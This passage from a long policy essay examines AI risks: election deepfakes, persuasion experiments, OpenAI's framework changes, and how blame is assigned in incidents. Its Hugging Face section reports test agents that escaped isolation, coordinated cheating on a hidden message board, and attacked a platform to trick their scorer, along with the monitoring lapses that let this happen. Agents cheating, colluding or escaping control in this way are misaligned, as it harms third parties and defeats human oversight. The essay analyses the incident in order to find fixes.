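| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
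| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, and the rating rose in seven of the eight rows. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in May, narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in June. It is the only support for distraction in the table. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale is unlikely.

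This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people dismiss present harms, but much weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage. People can also rate every risk as more worrying at once, whereas spending more of a budget on one risk leaves less for the others. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but leaves the question open for agendas, funding, expertise and regulators, where distraction would do the most damage if it occurred.

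### When one scare prepares for another

The February experiment found that reading about catastrophe also made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. Something similar can happen in institutions, when the staff and expertise they fund in response to a scare prove useful for other problems. Searching for Russian accounts after 2016 made Facebook better able to find the Myanmar army's covert pages in 2018.

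Britain's AI Safety Institute is a more mixed example. The government set it up in 2023, largely out of concern about extreme risks from the most powerful models. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and gave it a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child abuse. Experts funded because of fears of catastrophe could then work on crimes already taking place. But the government also said the institute would not focus on bias, which gave some support to those who had worried about distraction in 2023.

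Work that a scare prompted can end when the scare does. When the American government turned against misinformation research in 2025, it cut work on fabricated video too. Thierer suggests that a scare can also hurt later efforts by making people stop believing institutions that have raised false alarms. A regulator that people no longer believe might have plenty of money and staff and still find that nobody acts on its warnings.

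### What would measure crowding out

To measure crowding out, one has to compare what the neglected risk received with what it would have received without the scare.

Crowding-out rate = (expected spending on the neglected risk − actual spending on it) / increase in spending on the feared risk

A rate of 1 means every extra dollar for the feared risk came from the neglected one. A rate of 0 means none did, and a negative rate means the scare increased funding for both.

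Suppose an agency spends $20 million a year on each of two risks and, after a scare, spends $35 million on the feared risk and $17 million on the other. If a similar agency untouched by the scare raised its spending on the second risk from $20 million to $22 million, the first agency would probably have done the same. The second risk then lost $5 million, or about 33 cents for each dollar added to the feared risk. Comparing only the first agency's spending before and after the scare would put the loss at $3 million, or 20 cents per added dollar. The example is invented, and the hard part in practice would be finding a similar agency that the scare did not touch.

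To show whether funders or researchers turned away from a neglected risk, a funding agency would need to release its rejected applications as well as its grants, with the subject, reviewers' scores and sum requested for each. If proposals on that risk became less likely to be funded at the same score, the agency had changed its priorities. If fewer proposals on it arrived, researchers had turned away from it first, perhaps because they expected to be rejected.

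For a company, the equivalent records are staff hours on each risk, job openings, computing time for safety tests and the backlog of unresolved reports. Facebook's figure for the share of moderation time spent on content from outside the United States covers only 2020. The same figure for 2015 would help show whether anger over the 2016 election drew effort away from other countries or whether the company was already neglecting them.

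Researchers would also have to name the risk they think was neglected before looking at the budget records. In any large budget, spending on something will have fallen in the years after a scare, and it is easy to pick that item out afterwards and blame the scare for the cut.

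## Which AI priorities came from the social media years?

Politicians who carried priorities from social media to AI often said so. On 16 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, a US Senate subcommittee held its first hearing on rules for AI. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording in which software trained on his speeches imitated his voice, reading words written by ChatGPT (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He told the witnesses that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to deal with AI before the threats became real.

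Senator Cory Booker made a similar complaint, according to Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media*, and Tech Policy Press' *To Move Forward with AI* (2023) described the sentiment as common to both parties. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said the mistake was choosing "to delay and disregard the danger" (his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). The Senate then passed a child safety bill for social media by 91 votes to 3, and by the time of a hearing after that vote, the lesson had become "don't trust big tech" (Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*).

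The argument is mostly about timing, so it can hold even if the claims about the 2016 election were wrong. But it holds only if social media did serious harm and an earlier law could have prevented it. Blumenthal's example was predators and toxic content reaching children. The predators were real, but they were a smaller problem than people thought and worked differently.

It is much less clear whether an earlier law would have helped. Congress moved early against online pornography, and the House moved early against MySpace, each time with a poor understanding of the harm. Section 230, which Blumenthal gave as an example of a past mistake, came out of the fight over pornography.

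Blumenthal also wanted AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. Of these demands, experience with social media best supports the case for access, because researchers who lost Facebook's data could no longer check most claims about the company.

### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

At the 2023 hearing, the psychologist Gary Marcus predicted that outsiders would use AI to affect elections, and that chatbots might shape opinions more than social media could. Some legislators had been worrying about AI in elections for years. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate, and California restricted deceptive fakes of candidates in the 60 days before a vote. The same year, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, partly because people might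 use it to generate misinformation.

In January 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. The ranking reflected the fears of about 1,500 surveyed experts. The next month, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference. They promised to look for and respond to realistic fake audio, video and images of candidates, and to false information about how to vote. The accord didn't cover chatbots that argue with voters in text.

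Well over twenty American states now have laws on election deepfakes. California passed tougher laws in 2024, including one that required large platforms to block or label the fakes. A federal judge struck down that law in 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230.

The best-known account of how AI was used in the 2024 elections is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They reviewed every case in a worldwide database kept by the magazine *WIRED*.

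- In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice used a clone of it to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid reprisals.
- In the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most.
- Crude edits were far more common than deepfakes. The News Literacy Project, which teaches people to judge news, found seven times as many in the American election.

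The case that caused the most alarm was a robocall in January 2024 that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the man who made it said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. The consultant who hired him said he had wanted to warn people about AI. The consultant faced a $6 million fine, and a jury later acquitted him of the criminal charges. The same article reports that AI did not drive the two big false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

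Britain's Alan Turing Institute reached similar conclusions. Its security researchers identified 16 viral cases of AI fakes or disinformation during the British general election and 11 across the European and French elections, and found no sign that they had changed a result.

These counts leave out fakes that circulated in private messages, since nobody can list them. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about cost is also stronger for one fake than for thousands in different languages. But they think cost was never the main obstacle. People who spread falsehoods need an audience, and most of them reach people who already agree.

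*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the shortage of deception, which is that influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious or promotional because hiding it could bring lawsuits and damage their reputations. If so, the laws and the public alarm may have helped to limit deception in 2024, which makes the shortage weaker evidence that the alarm was unnecessary.

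If fear of election fakes took attention from a worse problem, that problem was most likely fake sexual images of real people. A security company that counted deepfake videos online in 2019 found that 96% were pornographic. But election fakes don't seem to have drawn lawmakers' attention away from these images. California passed laws on both kinds of fake that year, and the main federal law on deepfakes, the Take It Down Act of 2025, covers intimate images but not elections.

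Another candidate is the election risk from generative AI. Integrity Institute's *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, by someone who had worked on election safety at large technology companies, argues that AI mostly makes old harms easier on platforms that have never fixed their known weaknesses. This is plausible, but the piece gives no figures for what the platforms would otherwise have done. ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”*, the press release for Grady and Castro's 2023 report, instead lists deepfakes among the real risks that the panic was hiding.

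By the American midterms of November 2026, the public argument had shifted to data centres. Opposition to them had become one of the most bipartisan issues of the campaign, according to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026). This is evidence of what angered voters, but to learn whether fakes did more damage than in 2024, researchers need to count the 2026 cases and compare them with the earlier ones.

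### What chatbots can do to opinions

There is evidence, by contrast, that chatbots can change people's political views by arguing with them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points toward the model's position compared with people who had no such conversation.

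The experiments also tested the theory that had made Cambridge Analytica famous, that messages are more persuasive when tailored with personal data. Giving the models personal information about participants added only 0.43 points, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. Telling models to concentrate on information worked better. Those models moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible.

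Many of the factual claims were wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring or from conversation. In the British experiments, however, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the advantage of dialogue may depend on the setting.

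Another team, led by Hause Lin, tested whether chatbots could change opinions about candidates. Before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposition supporters reached ten points. About one respondent in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in the other two countries, said they had changed how they meant to vote (News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that real campaigns may be different.

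Chatbots now also out-persuade elite debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human opponents, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for cash prizes, but the AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further. Practising against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

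The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, as whether they felt lied to had almost no relationship with the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This suggests that in elections, AI might do more to get supporters to vote than to win over opponents. But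 signing a petition takes only a minute, and nobody has yet shown the same effect on turnout.

#### How much of it lasts

In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. The researchers who tested the debaters followed up with 2,782 of their participants after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

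These figures allow a rough estimate of how many voters a campaign's bots would have to talk to in order to decide an election. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points in 2016, and each voter who switches sides closes the gap by two votes. If one person in 25 switched after talking to a bot, as the American respondents reported, and all of them switched in the same direction, the campaign would need conversations with about one Wisconsin voter in ten just before election day. If it held them a month earlier and a third of the effect lasted, it would need almost three in ten.

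Campaigns are unlikely to manage that with their own bots. The participants in these experiments were paid, and few voters will spend 14 minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot unpaid. Voters may also be wary, since people find a chatbot less convincing when they think it is politically biased (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*).

The companies whose chatbots people already use have far more reach. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. After 2016, politicians worried about outsiders with fake accounts, and the laws on deepfakes are aimed at people like them, but the experiments give more reason to watch the developers.

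Several of the researchers work at Britain's AI Security Institute, so some of the best evidence on persuasion received funding partly because of fears about extreme risks.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI made persuasion a formal safety priority before most of this evidence existed. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed four kinds of catastrophic risk to track, each with four levels: persuasion, cyberattacks, biological and other such weapons, and AI that acts on its own. A model reached "medium" for persuasion if it was as convincing as an ordinary opinion article or a conversation with a typical person. "High" meant "a country-wide change agent", which could dramatically affect elections. "Critical" meant the model could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place.

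The levels mention elections, biased journalism and scams, but not social media. A link to 2016 is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one given why the company had held back GPT-2.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) stated that persuasion did not meet the new criteria for tracking, but did not specify which ones it failed. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules against political manipulation and by investigating misuse, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

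| Criterion | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible route to severe harm | Partly. The route to changed opinions is clear, but the route from there to mass harm is not |
| Measurable | Yes. Experiments with tens of thousands of people measure it |
| Severe | Doubtful. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Net new since 2021 | Probably. Cheap persuasion at an expert's level did not exist then |
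| Immediate or impossible to remedy | Mostly no. Opinions drift back, although an election result stands |

The severity test is the main reason election manipulation falls outside the definition. An election won by manipulation might kill nobody and cause no easily measured economic loss, so it would fail the test however bad it was for the country. The definition suits explosions and epidemics. OpenAI was entitled to limit its framework to harms of that kind, but that was a choice about which harms to count, and new evidence on how persuasive the models are would not change it.

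Experts disagreed about the decision. In Goldman and Kahn (2025), *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects deepfakes, called it a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously thought it was reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service, because persuasion is hard to test for before release and its danger is vaguer than that of a weapon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company had not even kept persuasion on its list of topics for further research.

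That objection seems right to me on grounds of consistency, and the later experiments strengthen it, but the evidence matters more than my opinion. A model that beats champion debaters has passed the 2023 description of "medium".

OpenAI never specified how it would test whether a model was a country-wide change agent, so nobody can tell whether today's models would have been rated "high" and needed stronger safeguards before release.

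Other companies and governments have since made manipulation a risk category again. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a warning level for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with European and Californian rules, lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI sets levels of danger for the other three, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor models after release.

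There is also a case for OpenAI ranking cyberattacks, a category it had kept, above persuasion. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and nothing in the persuasion experiments is as urgent. But a company can rank persuasion lower and still test for it, and a test costs little compared with training a model.

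### Feeds as the example of a misaligned machine

Social media also gave AI safety researchers a favourite example of misalignment, in which a machine's objective differs from what people want. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that building machines to pursue a fixed objective is dangerous, because people are bad at writing down everything they care about and the machine will disregard whatever the objective leaves out. His real-life example is social media companies telling their feed algorithms to maximise clicks. Russell thinks the algorithms did this by changing people until their clicks were easier to predict, rather than just showing them what they liked. People with extreme views are more predictable, he argues, so the feeds pushed users towards the extremes.

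Whether a recommendation algorithm learns to change a user's preferences depends on whether it maximizes only the next click or total clicks over time. Suppose a user clicks on 50% of moderate posts and 30% of extreme ones, but after seeing ten extreme posts she clicks on 80% of them. Over 100 posts, a feed of moderate posts gets 50 clicks, while a feed of extreme posts gets 75 (3 from the first ten and 72 from the other ninety). An algorithm that maximizes only the next click will always choose the moderate post, but one that maximizes clicks over all 100 posts will learn to shift her preferences by showing her extreme ones.

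Most feeds of the 2010s ranked each post by how the user was likely to react to it, which is closer to predicting the next click than to planning for later ones. But in 2018, Google researchers described using a method on YouTube that can take later clicks into account. Russell and three colleagues showed in 2022 that such algorithms can learn to shift the preferences of simulated users. Nobody has shown that a real feed did so, and the studies of YouTube and Facebook give little evidence that feeds radicalised large numbers of people.

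A weaker version of the example holds up better. Companies told algorithms to maximise engagement, which is not the same as what users want. In an experiment on Twitter in 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that the ranked feed showed people more political posts expressing anger and hostility than a chronological feed did, and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose. The algorithm's objective differed from what people wanted, without any plan to change them.

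Russell's argument rests on two claims, that people will leave something out of the objective and that a capable machine will exploit the omission, so it doesn't require even this much. He illustrates it with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Small experiments support it too, such as a 2016 test in which an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. If the story about feeds is false, Russell loses his evidence that this kind of failure has already changed a society, but not his reasons for expecting it from more capable systems. The incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence about what to expect from those systems than feeds were.

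The example of an algorithm radicalising people can still mislead readers about who is responsible. Facebook's staff could change the ranking when they wanted to, as they did around the 2020 election. Saying that the algorithm radicalised people on its own turns managers' decisions into one of Deborah Stone's mechanical stories, and nobody is held responsible for choosing the algorithm's objective.

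## How is blame for AI incidents being assigned?

More than fifteen years before the arguments about rogue AI agents, Americans argued about whether software was making Toyotas accelerate by themselves. In August 2009, an off-duty highway patrol officer and three of his relatives died in a crash near San Diego after the accelerator of their borrowed Lexus jammed. Toyota, which owns Lexus, recalled millions of cars, first because floor mats could trap the pedal and later because some pedals could stick.

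Drivers kept reporting runaway cars, and many people suspected the electronic system that had replaced the cable between the pedal and the engine. AutoInformed's *NRC Agrees Toyota Unintended Acceleration Mechanical* describes how publicity and congressional hearings in 2009 and 2010 led to a national study of car electronics.

### How investigators handled Toyota

At Congress's request, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, asked NASA engineers to examine the electronics. NHTSA itself reviewed its complaint database, warranty data and crash investigations, according to the National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*.

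In results released in February 2011, NASA's engineers found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations in Toyotas, and trapped and sticking pedals remained the only known causes, according to Auto Rental News. Earlier data from recorders in 58 crashed Toyotas showed no braking at all in 35 of the cars, which suggests that many drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. NHTSA also concluded that publicity had driven much of the rise in complaints, so the rise was poor evidence of a new defect.

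IEEE Spectrum quotes the transport secretary, Ray LaHood, as saying that "there is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." NASA's team was more careful, writing that the lack of proof did not rule out the electronics as a cause.

Regulators could act without settling that. The US Department of Transportation listed several possible measures, including a rule requiring brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals. Brake override helps with trapped or sticking pedals and many electronic faults. It doesn't help a driver who presses only the accelerator by mistake, so NHTSA also considered research on pedal placement.

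In 2012, after the scare over unintended acceleration in Toyotas, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, advised NHTSA to develop a long-term strategy for overseeing car electronics and set up a standing panel of outside experts. This was partly to make another such controversy less likely. The committee did not want NHTSA to start supervising designs closely, as aviation regulators do, because that would need "substantial justification and resources". *NAS Report on Vehicle Electronics and UA*, by the vehicle-defect consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, accused the committee of trying to have it both ways. But the advice seems sensible to me. Cars were going to contain more software whatever had happened in the Toyotas, so NHTSA needed the expertise even if this alarm was false.

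In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury became the first to accept that faulty electronics had made a Toyota accelerate, according to International Business Times' *Oklahoma Jury Finds Toyota Liable For Sudden Acceleration Fault*. The car had crashed in 2007, injuring the driver and killing her passenger. The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before jurors could add punitive damages (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013).

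Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, wrote that his team had found the malfunction NASA looked for and missed. The Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) reproduces his account, in which he doubts that anyone can find his 800-page report outside the court system. This makes his claim hard for other engineers to check. The same month, a California jury cleared Toyota over a different fatal Camry crash, according to the NZ Herald.

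Toyota's largest penalty arose from allegations that it misled the public about floor mats and sticking pedals, not from claims about software. In March 2014, it agreed to pay $1.2 billion to resolve a criminal charge of wire fraud, an agreement mentioned in Safety Research & Strategies' *Unfortunate Chapter Continues*. Software may have caused a few of the crashes, but evidence from the data recorders makes it unlikely that it caused most of them.

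### Probable cause and legal fault

The Oklahoma and California juries could both have been right, because each decided what had happened in one crash and whether Toyota should pay for it. NHTSA needed to know what was causing unintended acceleration across Toyotas and how to prevent it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and some road accidents, deliberately separates finding the cause of an accident from deciding who owes money or deserves punishment. It publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Companies therefore have less reason to fight its conclusions. The board can also name causes that break no law, such as a confusing cockpit display.

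People tend to blame whoever was nearest to an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. EPIC, a community of ethnographers, explains Elish's idea this way: when the whole system fails, the human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology.

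For example, in March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to sit at the wheel and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged Vasquez and decided not to charge Uber.

The NTSB also gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, but it listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the car drove itself, and its software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crossings. It had also cut the crew from two people to one. Convicting Vasquez would not have fixed any of these problems.

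Juries can divide the blame. In 2025 a jury considering a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Unlike attributable fractions, which they resemble, these percentages always add up to 100%.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they exploited weaknesses that were not new, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The NCSC had earlier predicted that AI would mostly improve existing attack methods up to 2027.

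AI and poor security can both cause the same attack. Suppose attackers using AI break into 100 organisations in a month. Without AI they would have broken into only 30, and if the organisations had followed good security practice, only 5 of the 100 attacks would have succeeded. AI then accounts for 70% of the break-ins and poor security for 95%. Asking which is easier to change is more useful than arguing over which is really to blame.

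Officials who blame only AI will concentrate on restricting models, and an organisation with an old, unprotected password will still be easy to break into. Blaming only poor security may lead them to overlook the companies and sellers that supply the attackers. Some attackers get their models from illegal resellers, which AI companies can try to shut down. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. This criticism of budgets suggests a different response from regulating AI models.

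The NCSC's diagnosis calls for caution for two reasons. The agency sees the attacks that victims notice and report, and it admits that today's AI tools are easy to detect but later ones might be stealthier. It also advises organisations on defending themselves, so it may pay more attention to causes those organisations can fix.

The diagnosis could also go out of date quickly. A week later, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, one with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC still advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes, but it now advised installing the fixes within hours. The November finding covered attacks that criminals were already carrying out, many of them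 with cheap open models, rather than what the strongest models could do.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents off the internet. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

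#### What the agents were after

The first explanation for the attack, which Fortune (2026) gave in late July, was that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. A month later, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave a stranger one. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked.

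About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In their reasoning, these agents most often said they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, according to Greenblatt's summary. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

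The agents' reason for attacking matters for deciding what to fix. If they had only needed answers, OpenAI could have focused on keeping answers out of their reach, but most of them already had one, so that would not have stopped the attack. Teaching models to stop when they cannot complete a task honestly would probably do more. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

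The evidence about motive has limits, partly because a model's written reasoning may leave out what produced its behaviour. OpenAI also supplied the data and agreed only to an investigation of the agents' behaviour, almost entirely from 7 to 13 July. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes.

#### OpenAI's explanation and California's

OpenAI blames both its models and its own precautions. During training, it had reinforced some of the cheating that later appeared in the tests. Neither the protections on its public products nor its monitoring of models' reasoning covered these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved the monitors after learning of the incident.

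Staff had also missed warnings. One team noticed an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in how it escalated warnings, rather than turning those staff into a moral crumple zone, as it easily could have. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

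On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it put growth ahead of safety and misled the public about its precautions. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta rejecting the idea "that we can pass off the blame to machines".

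OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be true, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI knew of the danger and tested its models without enough supervision.

California and OpenAI also disagree about how the company discovered the incident. California's lawyers write that, by OpenAI's own claim, it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July led it to discover the connection, and that it then notified Hugging Face. If California is right, OpenAI needs to improve its detection even more than it has admitted.

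| Main cause | Work that should come first | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Training reinforced cheating | Reward models for stopping or reporting an impossible task | Misbehaviour that nobody anticipated in training |
| Weak isolation | Stronger barriers between tests and the internet | The tendency to look for a way out |
| Poor monitoring and escalation | Watch internal tests and give staff clear authority to halt them | Actions that happen faster than people can respond |
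| Managers favoured speed over safety | Outside inspection and penalties | The technical faults, unless managers then fix them |

The evidence supports the first three causes, and fixing any one of them might have prevented the attack. California has to prove the fourth. A court can order OpenAI to supervise its tests better, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model won't cheat, and finding out will take research however the case ends.

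### Suicides after chatbot use

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been suicidal before he began using it.

An earlier lawsuit, over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida, accused Character.AI of designing a chatbot that drew him into an intense emotional relationship. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what caused his death. In June 2026 the state of Florida sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing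 serious risks and suppressing internal warnings.

Saved conversations can show what a chatbot wrote, but not what the person would have done without it. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which makes a harmful reply more plausible in cases where someone talked to the chatbot for months.

A list of users who died by suicide is not enough to show that a chatbot contributed to their deaths. More than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week in October 2025, and about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 users would die by suicide each year, or 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. This figure is rough because users differ from the world's population in age and country, but reporters and lawyers would still find many users among the dead.

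This calculation doesn't show that chatbots are harmless either. If they raised the risk by 5%, they would cause about 3,600 extra deaths a year, and if they lowered it by 5%, they would prevent as many. Neither effect would be visible in individual cases. Measuring the effect would require comparing users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or randomly assigning different safeguards and tracking what happens to users.

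OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week. So even if chatbots cause a very small share of suicides, improving how they respond could do a lot of good, and it costs much less than most ways of reaching people in crisis.

The right improvement depends on how the harm happens. If chatbots give dangerous replies, companies should test long conversations and train models to respond better. If people become emotionally dependent on chatbots, better crisis messages will not help much, and companies would have to change the features that encourage people to treat a chatbot as their closest friend. If people who are already suicidal turn to chatbots because they have nobody else, the most useful work may be connecting them to human help. Keeping children off chatbots would reduce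 dangerous replies and emotional dependence among them, but it could leave some suicidal children with no one to talk to. As with the social media trials, a verdict about one death would not show how common such deaths are.

### Who has to report an incident

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so whether the law required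 a report probably depends on that last category.

Another California law covers companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports will give researchers the number of referrals but no information about what happened to the users afterwards.

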